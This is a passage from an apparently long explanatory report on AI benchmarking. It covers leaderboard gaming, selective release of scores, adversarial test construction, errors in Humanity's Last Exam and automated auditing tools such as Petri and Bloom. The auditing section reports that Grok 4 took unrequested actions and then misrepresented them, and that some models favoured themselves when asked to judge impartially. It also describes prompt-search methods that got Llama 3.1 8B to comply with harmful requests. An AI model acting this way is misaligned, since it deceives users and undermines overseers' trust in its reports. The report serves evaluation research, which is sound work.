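CR = 100 × [−Σ log₂ p(xₜ | earlier tokens)] / 8N.

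A text of 1,000 bytes normally takes up 8,000 bits. A model with a compression rate of 6% could store it in 480 bits. A lower rate means better prediction.

The July 2026 edition uses 500 samples from each of 14 categories, including news, fiction, code and scientific papers. Tan and colleagues tested 80 models. In the main results, Gemma-4-31B had the best average compression, 6.00%, and the smallest model, Falcon-H1-0.5B, had 9.88%. Compression of technical text correlated strongly with accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU (rank correlation −0.884). Much of that correlation may reflect model size, since a curve based on size alone accounts for 91.5% of the variation in overall compression.

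The method has no answer key that could leak and no answer format that a model could fail to follow, which avoids ArxivRoll's main problem. But it only suits base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and it requires access to their token probabilities. It therefore can't rank the finished models that most people use. A developer can also improve the score by training on more text of the same kinds, though that is closer to real learning than memorising answers is.

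### How a hidden test leaks through its scores

The attack with random answer sheets described earlier needs only a test's scores, so hiding the questions does not prevent it. With k submissions and n questions, the possible error grows with √(k/n). Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a way for competition organisers to limit this by releasing a score only when it is a clear improvement. Their algorithm repeats three steps for each submission:

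1. The organiser computes the submission's error rate on the hidden answers.
2. If that rate beats the contestant's previous best by more than a margin η, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of η, releases it and records it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, the organiser shows the previous best again.

Suppose the margin is one percentage point and a contestant's best error rate is 20%. A submission with an error rate of 19.6% returns "20%", and one with 18.7% returns "19%". The attack depends on small differences between random answer sheets, which the contestant can no longer see. Because error rates lie between 0 and 1, a contestant can see at most about 1/η improvements, where η is the margin, however many sheets they submit.

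Blum and Hardt proved that, with high probability, the displayed best score then stays within a constant times (log k / n)^(1/3) of the truth, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions. When submissions rise from 100 to 10,000, √k grows tenfold, but the cube root of log k grows by only about 26%. However, halving this error bound takes eight times as many questions instead of four. They also proved that no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than √(log k / n).

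Choosing η in advance is difficult, so a second version of the algorithm sets the margin from the data. It releases a score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. In a simulation with 4,000 hidden answers, the attack produced a large false lead under ordinary scoring and only a small one under this version. Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle. That contest had little overfitting, possibly because contestants who keep only clear improvements are already doing much the same thing as the Ladder.

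The Ladder's guarantee applies to each account separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant controls. The Ladder also withholds the scores of submissions that don't improve on the best so far. That works for a contest, but a buyer who wants to know how good every model is would need those scores.

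### Picking the best of many versions

Statistics gives the size of the gain from publishing only the best of several scores. Suppose k versions of a model are equally good, and each score equals their true level plus an independent, normally distributed error. Measured in standard errors, the highest score is expected to exceed the true level by

E(k) = ∫ x · k φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx,

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k − 1 errors are all below x. For ten versions, E(k) is 1.54, which comes to 3.4 points in the earlier example of a 500-task test.

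Versions of one model tend to fail the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller. With a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is √(1 − ρ) × E(k). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, show that ρ is easy to get wrong. For five versions of a small Qwen model, the correlation was 0.90 when all questions were pooled, but 0.46 for an average that gave two benchmarks equal weight. The smaller benchmark had 9% of the questions but caused 91% of the random variation in that average. With ten versions, a correlation of 0.90 implies an expected excess of 0.49 standard errors, while 0.46 implies 1.13.

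Yang and Chen also examined 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically significant, even without hidden selection.

Selection became a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, whose operator later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a model with score s₁ beats one with score s₂ with probability

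P = 1 / (1 + 10^((s₂ − s₁)/400)).

A ten-point lead therefore means winning about 51.4% of the votes. For a model that faces evenly matched opponents, n votes give a standard error of roughly 347/√n points. The versions receive different votes, so their errors are close to independent. Luck alone should then raise the best score by about this much:

| Equal versions tested | Excess in standard errors | Points with 1,000 votes each | Points with 3,000 votes each |
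|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Developers could withdraw the versions they did not want, and the site did not publish the scores of withdrawn versions. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

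To measure the benefit, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that the identical copies' scores lay within each other's margins of error. In Arena's own simulation, 50 tests with 3,000 votes each raise the best score by about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table, and the gain disappears as new votes arrive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests much larger gains but gives conflicting figures, about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary and about 50 from 20 in the main text. According to an unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*,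 the simulation behind these figures depends on an arbitrary spread of scores and does not separate luck from real differences between versions.

The reply is convincing about luck, because fresh votes correct for it, but they don't correct for a developer choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters, which may not be the most capable one. The 38-point difference between the two versions of the larger model is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects more than chance. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the operators had not addressed the unpublished scores of the losing versions.

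Private testing also lets developers collect users' prompts with each version they test. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by an AI judge, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much on the live site.

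The rules have since become stricter. The policy LMArena (2025) published that May labels a released model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes if the developer tested more than ten versions in parallel. Developers still received the scores of unreleased versions privately under that policy. Arena's April policy (2026) requires developers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they intend to release.

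### Secrecy and outside checking

Hiding questions also hides mistakes in them. OpenAI could read the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, so it was able to estimate that about 30% of them were broken. When a test is secret, outsiders must trust its maintainer to find such faults, and the maintainer may have an interest in the results. Scale AI, whose researchers made GSM1k, runs private leaderboards called SEAL and also sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues warn that Scale AI's training data may resemble its tests, which would favour the developers that buy the data.

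One proposal is for a test's maintainer to keep its content (the questions, answers and scoring rules) private but publish its design, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, the American college admission exam, works roughly like this. Its questions stay confidential, but its owner publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US standards agency NIST keeps the images in its face recognition test secret, often even after the evaluation, and publishes its protocols and analyses of errors.

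Outsiders can use a published design to judge whether a test measures the right thing, but not to check whether the answers to individual questions are correct. Independent auditors with access to the questions could check the answers. Delayed publication also helps, because it lets outsiders find mistakes, though late. ArxivRoll releases each test after use, and Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025.

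Secrecy can also change what developers train for. A developer who knows that a benchmark tests algebra and Python can train heavily on both without seeing any of its questions. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyses this as a game. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and the developer may know others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer's best choice is to train for that set. If the set leaves out something important, it cannot guarantee the best result for society.

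If the evaluator commits to drawing a task at random after the developer has finished the model, the developer's best choice is to train for everything that might come up, including tasks the evaluator has never thought of. How well this works depends on what the developer believes the test will cover. A developer who correctly guesses that a secret test covers only coding will still train mainly for coding.

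A score based on one random task is very noisy. Using k tasks divides the variance by about k, but reveals k tasks to the developer in every round. Truong and colleagues show that after t rounds, the loss to society is at most a fraction kt / (kt + F) of its maximum, where F is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 such tasks and eight revealed per round, this bound reaches one half after 50 rounds. With one task per round, it is 11% after 50 rounds, but each score has nearly three times the standard error of an eight-task score.

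Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kinds doesn't solve this, because the developer gradually learns which kinds to expect. The evaluator also has to change the mix of kinds, for example by adding tasks on which users report failures. In simulations based on results from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the worst outcomes came from revealing many tasks and correcting the mix slowly, as many public benchmarks do by default. The simulations assume eight underlying skills and a developer who trades them off against one another, so they illustrate the theory but don't test it on real developers.

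### Comparing one version with the next

Changing the questions makes it hard to measure progress. If the best model scores 80% on one version of a test and a newer model scores 75% on the next, the new questions may be harder, or the new model may be worse. School examiners deal with this by repeating some questions. In the simplest version of item response theory, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

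P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

Only the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − b, matters, so the zero point of each version's scale is arbitrary. Questions that appear in both versions connect the scales. If their average difficulty is 0.5 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one, adding 0.8 to every ability on the new scale converts it to the old one. A model at 1.0 on the new version would then be at 1.8 on the old.

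This conversion also introduces error. If the shift varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.5, an average over 20 shared questions has a standard error of 0.11. After nine successive replacements, the accumulated standard error is 0.34, enough to move a model's estimated chance of answering a question correctly from 50% to 58%.

Leaks cause a worse error because they always bias scores in the same direction. The shared questions are the oldest in each new version and so the most likely to be in the training data. If leaks make them 0.3 easier for new models, the conversion adds 1.1 instead of 0.8, and every new model appears 0.3 better than it is. Replacing the shared questions more often reduces this risk but requires more links in the chain. Saturation also weakens the link, because questions that every new model answers correctly provide little information about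 how to convert between the scales.

Evaluators can instead link versions through models, by running last year's models on this year's questions. Chatbot Arena depends on similar links. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the item response formula, with an opponent in place of a question. Singh and colleagues found that the site had stopped or nearly stopped showing users 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. If old and new models share too few opponents, the comparisons split into separate clusters, and Singh and colleagues warn that rankings across those clusters become unreliable. Users' prompts also change over time, so an old model's score may reflect a different mix of tasks from a new model's.

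Models with public weights make better links between versions of a test than commercial models, because anyone can rerun them, while a developer may withdraw a commercial model. Tests like Uncheatable Eval can therefore score the same old models on each new collection of text. But on tests with right and wrong answers, old models eventually fail almost every question on the new version, which makes them as poor a link as a question that every model gets right.

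## Questions written to defeat current models

To make sure new questions are hard, an evaluator can try each one on a strong model and keep only those the model gets wrong. The best model then scores near zero at first, which delays saturation. But this filter also keeps questions whose recorded answer is wrong, and it puts the filtering model at a disadvantage against other models.

### Writers, checkers and a model that improves

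Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built a large test this way. Its task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether a passage makes a statement definitely true, definitely false or neither. One passage defines a melee weapon as a weapon for hand-to-hand combat, as opposed to a ranged weapon. A writer added the statement "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." That is false, but the model judged it true. Each round of collection went as follows:

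1. A paid online worker gets a passage and a target answer, such as "definitely false", and writes a statement to match.
2. The target model answers at once, and the writer sees the probability it assigns to each answer. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
3. If the model is wrong, two other people check the statement, and a third breaks any tie. The researchers discard it if the checkers' verdict still differs from the writer's.
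4. Some of the confirmed errors become that round's test. The other examples, including those the model got right, go into the training data.
5. The researchers train a stronger model and start again with new passages.

The first target was BERT, a language model from 2018. Later rounds used groups of models based on RoBERTa, a stronger successor, so that writers could not rely on the quirks of a single model.

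| Round | Target | Examples | Apparent model errors | Confirmed model errors | Minutes per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18,946 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.3 |
| 2 | RoBERTa group | 47,460 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 5.9 |
| 3 | Stronger RoBERTa group | 102,859 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 4.7 |

The third round added news, fiction and other kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate of confirmed errors kept falling, to 6.9%. The average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4 after the first round, partly because the limit on attempts was higher.

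Writers also changed their tactics. Of the questions that Nie and colleagues analysed, 38% from the first round involved numbers or dates, but only 10% from the third round did, while wordplay and unusual vocabulary became more common. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) suggests that writers had to find other weaknesses because a model trained on the first round's questions should get better at numbers.

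*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a public web platform with four tasks. The platform had 170,294 examples for language inference, 36,406 for answering questions about a passage, 19,975 for judging whether a text is positive or negative, and 41,255 for detecting hate speech. In each task, between 33% and 44% of the examples were confirmed model errors, which Kiela and colleagues took as a sign that language processing was far from solved.

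Those rates are hard to interpret. Nearly all the language inference examples came from Adversarial NLI. Nie and colleagues reported 9.5% confirmed errors for that dataset, but Dynabench lists 33.2%, presumably because the two figures have different denominators. The hate speech project offers better evidence that the loop improves models. After four rounds of retraining, its final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate diagnostic test, and beat the models HateCheck's creators had tested.

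### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Training on a few rounds of such data does not always make models more robust in general. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021) compared a single adversarial round with ordinary collection and found that the adversarial data improved performance only on other adversarial tests. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) examined whether many rounds would do better.

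To make 20 rounds affordable, the researchers used only ten passages and asked only whether a statement follows from the passage. Three groups of workers each wrote 550 statements a round, or 11,000 over the 20 rounds. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a RoBERTa model that never changed, and the third tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round. After checking, each group had between 6,911 and 7,684 statements left. The researchers then trained the same starting model separately on each group's statements and tested the resulting models on 979 statements that experts had written about the same passages without a model.

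After four rounds, models trained on statements written without a model did best. After 20 rounds, those trained on statements written against the updated model did best, with 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than those trained on statements written without a model. People scored 93.2%. The adversarial statements were longer and more varied, and their wording revealed less about the correct answer. A program that saw the statement but not the passage guessed correctly 69.7% of the time on statements written against the updated model and 75.4% on those written without a model.

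The gain in robustness was narrow. On two established tests with other passages, the models trained on all three collections did about as well as the starting model. When the researchers trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same data, the statements written against the updated model led to only 16% fewer errors than those written without a model. Each adversarial statement also cost about twice as much to collect. The final test was not adversarial, so the experiment shows how useful such questions are as training data but doesn't show whether they rank models fairly.

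### Why progress can stall after three rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analyse the loop mathematically. Let D be the distribution of all cases that matter, and let f be a classifier that is always right. Developers choose from a family of classifiers H, which includes f. Training is competent but imperfect: on any distribution, it finds a classifier whose error rate is at most ε above the lowest possible. The theory ignores sampling error and assumes that writers find all of a classifier's errors, in their true proportions. From a starting distribution D₀, round t has three steps:

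1. Developers train a classifier hₜ on the current distribution Dₜ.
2. Writers return D̄ₜ, which is D restricted to the cases that hₜ gets wrong.
3. The organiser mixes D₀ with all the error distributions so far to form Dₜ₊₁.

A majority vote of the classifiers gives the final answer. If training were perfect (ε = 0), no two classifiers would make the same mistake, so a vote of three would always be right. For imperfect training, Shirali and colleagues prove that three rounds with equal mixture weights give a vote with error

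R(h₀, h₁, h₂) ≤ O(ε² + ε·d(D₀, D)),

provided that D₀ contains only cases that can occur under D. The distance d compares how often two classifiers disagree under D₀ and under D, and takes the largest difference over all pairs in H. If the starting distribution is close enough to D (d of order ε), the error is of order ε². For ε = 5%, that means a constant times 0.25%, where ordinary training on a fixed dataset guarantees only 5%.

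More rounds can't guarantee an error below order ε². For any number of rounds, three or more, and any weights in the mixture and the vote, there is a distribution D on which the loop can produce classifiers whose vote has an error of at least ε²/8. This theorem assumes that 1/ε is a whole number and that H has a VC dimension of at least 8/ε². The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. A companion theorem gives a similar limit for some much simpler families.

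The loop stalls because a new classifier can repeat old mistakes while correcting recent ones. In the second round, the first classifier's errors make up half of the mixture, so a new classifier with 5% error overall can get at most 10% of them wrong. Once the mixture has 20 equal parts, a classifier can get one part entirely wrong and still have only 5% error overall.

The theorem describes a worst case, so progress need not stop after three rounds. Wallace and colleagues saw gains for longer, but they stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy had begun to level off. Shirali and colleagues also simulated the loop with small models, 100 times on images and 50 times on language inference. They kept only examples that a base model had classified correctly, so an error of zero was possible. In both cases, the vote's average error levelled off above zero.

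A layered design can do better by treating the vote from a complete three-round loop as a single classifier. Writers look for that vote's errors, the organiser adds them to the mixture, and a new three-round loop starts from there. A final vote combines the results of three such loops. Under the same assumptions as before, its error is at most O(ε³ + ε²·d(D₀, D)). Shirali and colleagues prove that in the worst case the error can't fall below ε³/2 (for a VC dimension of at least 2/ε³), so the second layer doesn't always square the error again, to ε⁴, as they had hoped.

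This design needs nine rounds of training and writing instead of three. The loops can't run in parallel, because separate teams of writers might find the same weaknesses. A third layer would take 27 rounds, more than in any experiment Shirali and colleagues knew of.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Some benchmarks use the filter without retraining a model. The best known is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from experts competing for prize money. A question went on to human review only if frontier models failed to answer it (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, and reviewers narrowed these to the final set. Models therefore scored low at release because of how the questions were selected, and Phan and colleagues caution against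 treating small changes in near-zero scores as progress.

Several audits have found wrong answers in the set:

- FutureHouse, which builds AI systems that search the scientific literature, checked 321 chemistry and biology questions with its own software and outside experts. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, according to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*. The rest depended on interpretation. The benchmark's organisers later put the error rate at 18% in a review of their own.
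- *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions had an answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.
- Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had faults only in the explanation, which does not affect scores.

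Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. These are results from February 2026:

| Model | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

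Scores rose by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose text or answer had changed. For most models, the gain on the full set was about 26% of the gain on those questions, which implies that roughly a quarter of the questions tested were faulty. The models' ranking did not change, but Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9.

The repairs may exaggerate the gain somewhat. Experts made the final decisions, but the team also used models to flag suspicious questions and suggest corrections. If the experts checked the questions that models had missed most closely, the corrections would tend to favour the answers models had given. The team works at Alibaba, which develops Qwen.

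### How the filter collects wrong answers

Hurried review partly explains these errors. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. But the filter made their job much harder. It removes the many sound questions that a capable model answers correctly, but keeps those with a wrong recorded answer, because even a perfect model will seem to fail them.

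Suppose a share e of submitted questions have a wrong recorded answer, and the model solves a share p of the sound ones. If it never matches a wrong answer by chance, the share of wrong answers among the questions that pass the filter is

e / [e + (1 − e)(1 − p)].

If 5% of submitted questions have wrong answers and all of those pass the filter, a filter model that solves 80% of the sound questions will leave reviewers with a 21% error rate. A model that solves 95% of them will leave a 51% error rate, so a stronger filter model means a larger share of the remaining questions are wrong. For Humanity's Last Exam, about 13,000 questions passed out of 70,000 attempts. If every question with a wrong answer passed, the filter multiplied their share by about 5.4, and an initial error rate of 4% would have grown to more than 20% before human review. This estimate is rough because writers could revise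 a question and try again.

Adversarial NLI shows the same effect. Checkers confirmed 62% of apparent model errors in the first round but only 49% in each of the next two, when the target model was stronger. In the other cases, the model may have been right or the statement may have been ambiguous.

Repeating the loop does not remove bad labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that if a share δ of cases have random labels, with δ greater than ε, those cases make up at least a constant share of the mixture for on the order of δ/ε rounds. For example, if 10% of cases have random yes-or-no labels, any classifier gets about half of them wrong, which is 5% of all cases. If its errors on correctly labeled cases add another 1% of all cases, five-sixths of the errors that writers find will come from the random labels.

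### Different without being better

The filter also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models each solve 80% of the submitted questions and make independent errors. On a test of only the questions the first model failed, the first model scores zero and the second scores 80%, although they are equally good. Real models share many errors, so the gap is usually smaller. The model used as the filter may also score slightly above zero on a retest because its answers vary.

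The third-round test in Adversarial NLI was written to defeat RoBERTa models. After training on the first two rounds, RoBERTa scored 20.4% on it, below the 33% expected from random guessing. BERT, trained on nearly the same data, scored 33.4%. On MNLI, an ordinary test of the same skill, RoBERTa scored higher than BERT, 91.0% to 86.3%.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that tests limited to questions a filter model got wrong reward other models for being "different without being better". A developer could raise a new model's score by avoiding the filter model's training data, so that the new model makes different mistakes. The test would not reveal those mistakes because it leaves out the questions the filter model got right. It may also no longer cover skills that the filter model has mastered but others have not.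 *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* states a similar worry in its title.

Kiela and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend testing models on every past round and on good static tests, and mixing in ordinary questions. They also suggest using several different models as targets, but concede that this can't guarantee fairness to future models. If a question must defeat every target, fewer sound questions qualify, and questions with wrong answer keys make up a larger share of those that do.

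Bowman and Dahl also worry that adversarial collection reduces variety. In the 20-round experiment it increased variety, although ten passages are a small sample. Varied questions can also still leave out skills that the target model has mastered.

Bowman and Dahl prefer carefully checked static tests that are harder, larger or both. If such a test still contains many easy questions, it has to be very large to separate strong models. They estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%. The textbook formula for comparing two proportions gives about 12 times as many, which is still a lot for experts to write and check.

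They see more promise in adversarial competitions, which would compare models by how hard it is to find valid questions that defeat them. Attackers would target each model separately, so no single model would be put at a disadvantage by a test built from its own failures. The comparison is fair only if the attackers are equally skilled and put in equal effort, which is difficult to arrange with human writers but easier with automated auditors.

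## Automated auditors that search for bad behaviour

An automated auditor is a language model that invents test situations and runs them on a target model. It can make the same number of attempts against every target, which makes contests like those Bowman and Dahl proposed easier to arrange. The idea goes back to Perez and colleagues (2022), who used one language model to write attacks on another. Today's auditors can hold long conversations, simulate both the user and the software tools, and look for behaviour that can't be checked against an answer key, such as deceiving a user or sabotaging a task.

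### One audit from start to finish

Anthropic released an auditing tool called Petri as open-source software in October 2025, and a second one, Bloom, that December. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that the company has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, as version 3.0 came out. Meridian Labs has also rebuilt Bloom on top of Petri, and Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* documents how the combined tool works. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model leaks data:

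1. The evaluator describes the behaviour. Here, a model with access to tools secretly sends passwords or personal data to an outside destination without the user's consent.
2. A model turns the description into scenarios. One might give the target model a small company's customer records, tools for reading files and sending web requests, and a routine report to write.
3. The auditor model opens the conversation as the user. When the target model calls a tool, the auditor makes up what the tool returns. The company and its files do not exist.
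4. The target model responds and the auditor adapts. If the target model simply writes the report, the simulated user might mention an outside analytics service. The auditor gets 15 turns by default, and the evaluator can allow it to rewind the conversation and try a different approach.
5. A judge, usually another model, reads the transcript and scores the behaviour from 1 to 10. It also rates how realistic the scenario was and whether the target model seemed to recognise a test.
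6. The evaluator reads the transcripts with the highest scores. If the simulated user had asked the target model to send the records, for example, nothing secret happened and the judge was wrong.

### What Petri and Bloom have found

Petri is meant for exploration. Its auditor works from seed instructions, short descriptions of a situation to develop. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70, including situations in which several models could collude or a professional duty conflicts with ethics, bringing the total to 181. Anthropic ran each of the 181 twice per target model, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and once with GPT-5.1. Three judges scored each of the 362 transcripts, producing 1,086 sets of scores per target.

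Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. They rarely deceived users or helped with misuse. Earlier models much more often gave answers that could help someone make dangerous drugs or plan an attack. Grok 4 deceived users unusually often. It repeatedly took actions nobody had requested, then misrepresented them when the simulated user asked about them.

Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. Their absolute level depends on how many seed instructions could plausibly trigger each behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. The three judges were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the two leading models came from companies that supplied two of these judges and both auditors. If models rate others from the same company leniently, the comparisons were also biased towards the two leaders.

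*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures a single behaviour in depth. It has four stages, in which models analyse the behaviour, invent scenarios, run them and judge the results. It mainly reports the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. The researchers tested 16 models for four behaviours, including sabotage under instructions and going along with a user's delusions. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behaviour, 19,200 in total.

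To test whether Bloom detects what it is supposed to, Gupta and colleagues instructed Claude models to behave in ten odd ways, such as becoming more and more peppy as a conversation went on, and hid these instructions from the auditor and judge. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom detects behaviour a model shows regularly, but most of the instructed behaviours were far more common than the rare failures that worry evaluators most.

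Bloom also reproduced an earlier Anthropic ranking of four Claude models by how much they favour themselves when asked to judge impartially. Claude Sonnet 4 showed less of this bias when it could reason for longer, because it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. It did not choose the other options more evenly.

### What other searches optimise

The auditors in Petri and Bloom are general-purpose models that follow written instructions. Other methods give the search a quantity to maximise, and that quantity determines the kind of failure the search finds.

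Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained auditors by reinforcement learning. Several of them work at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The auditor receives a desired response y, such as the first words of an answer to a harmful request, and writes a prompt x to draw it out of the target model m. Training aims to maximise

E[log p_m(y | x)] + β₁ H(p_θ) − β₂ H(p_θ, p_m).

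The first term is the average log-probability that the target model gives the desired response. The second is the entropy of the auditor's prompts, which rewards variety. The third penalises prompts to which the target model assigns low probability, which keeps the auditor from writing gibberish. β₁ and β₂ are the weights of the last two terms.

Li and colleagues first trained the auditor to guess which prompt had produced a given response. They then had it write several prompts for each desired response and trained it to favour those that made the response more probable. The auditor got Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, to comply with all 50 harmful requests in a standard set when the researchers counted only the best of 25 prompts for each request.

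This training struggles with behaviour the target model almost never shows, because nearly every attempt earns the same low reward. A Transluce talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes a remedy in which a separate model proposes responses and the reward becomes a lower bound on how often the behaviour occurs. A standard inequality gives bounds of this kind. If p is the target model's distribution of responses to a prompt, q is the proposing model's, and s(y) is a judge's score between 0 and 1, then

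log E_p[s(y)] ≥ E_q[log s(y) + log p(y) − log q(y)].

An evaluator can estimate the right-hand side from the proposing model's responses, even if the target model would need millions of attempts to produce one of them itself. The calculation requires the target model's probabilities, so it suits models with public weights.

Task elicitation looks for questions that the target model answers wrongly. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina et al., 2025), the target model first takes an existing test. The auditor reads its answers and reasoning, proposes a weakness and writes new questions to test for it. A filter keeps questions that the target model gets wrong, that a judge considers valid, and that differ enough from one another. A program then groups these questions into weaknesses described in plain language. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini became more likely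 to accept a false claim when the prompt repeated it.

The grouped weaknesses are easier to interpret than a list of wrong answers, but the target model's error rate is meaningless, as it is on any test filtered for failures. Brown and colleagues also rank the weaknesses by novelty, which favours those where the models rank differently than on the original test. This can reveal tasks that a weak model handles and a stronger one does not.

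Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) present in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, looks for the most informative tasks, those that the target model passes about half the time. A program takes a basic request and adds complications, such as a role-play frame or a length limit. It tries the result on the target model several times and scores the task as

r = 1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5|,

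where p̂ is the share of attempts that passed. A task that the model passes half the time scores 1, and one that it always passes or always fails scores 0. The search returns to requests and complications that have scored well, and adds more complications when tasks turn out too easy.

To compare models, Wang and colleagues place the tasks on a difficulty scale from item response theory. They calibrate it with nine open-weight models, each attempting every task 40 times. Removing any one of the nine barely changed the order of difficulty (rank correlations of at least 0.978). When they ran the search on the nine models, stronger models received harder tasks, as intended.

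The scale is less reliable for models unlike the nine reference models. The evaluation placed five new models in four categories, and seven of the 20 placements fell outside the calibrated range. Falcon-H1R-7B scored +3.60 at refusing harmful requests, while the best reference model scored +1.05. After the search added tasks near Falcon's level, its estimate fell to +3.28, a change about ten times the stated standard error of 0.03. The best reference model would pass a task of difficulty 3.28 only about 10% of the time, so the task's estimated difficulty would depend largely on about four successes in 40 attempts. Evaluating frontier models would require a stronger reference group.

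### Why failures found are not a failure rate

Suppose an auditor makes 200 attempts on each of two models. Model A has many small weaknesses, and 5% of the auditor's situations trigger one. Model B has one weakness, which comes up in one of every 5,000 ordinary conversations and makes the model fail half the time when it does. The auditor happens to find it on attempt 40 and spends the other 160 attempts on variations, half of which also make the model fail.

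| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 | 200 |
| Failures found | 10 | 81 |
| Different weaknesses found | 10 | 1 |
| Failures per million ordinary conversations | 1,000 | 100 |

Model B appears eight times worse in the audit, but it fails a tenth as often in ordinary use. The ordinary-use rate in the last row is an assumption for A and follows from the description for B. The count for B also depends on luck. If each new situation has a 1% chance of exposing the weakness, there is a 13% chance that all 200 attempts miss it and the audit finds nothing. Counting different weaknesses ranks the two models correctly here, but only because B's weakness is rare. If it appeared in one conversation in 50, B would fail ten times as often as A, and the audit would still list one weakness for B.

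The failure rate in ordinary use is

Σ w(s) r(s),

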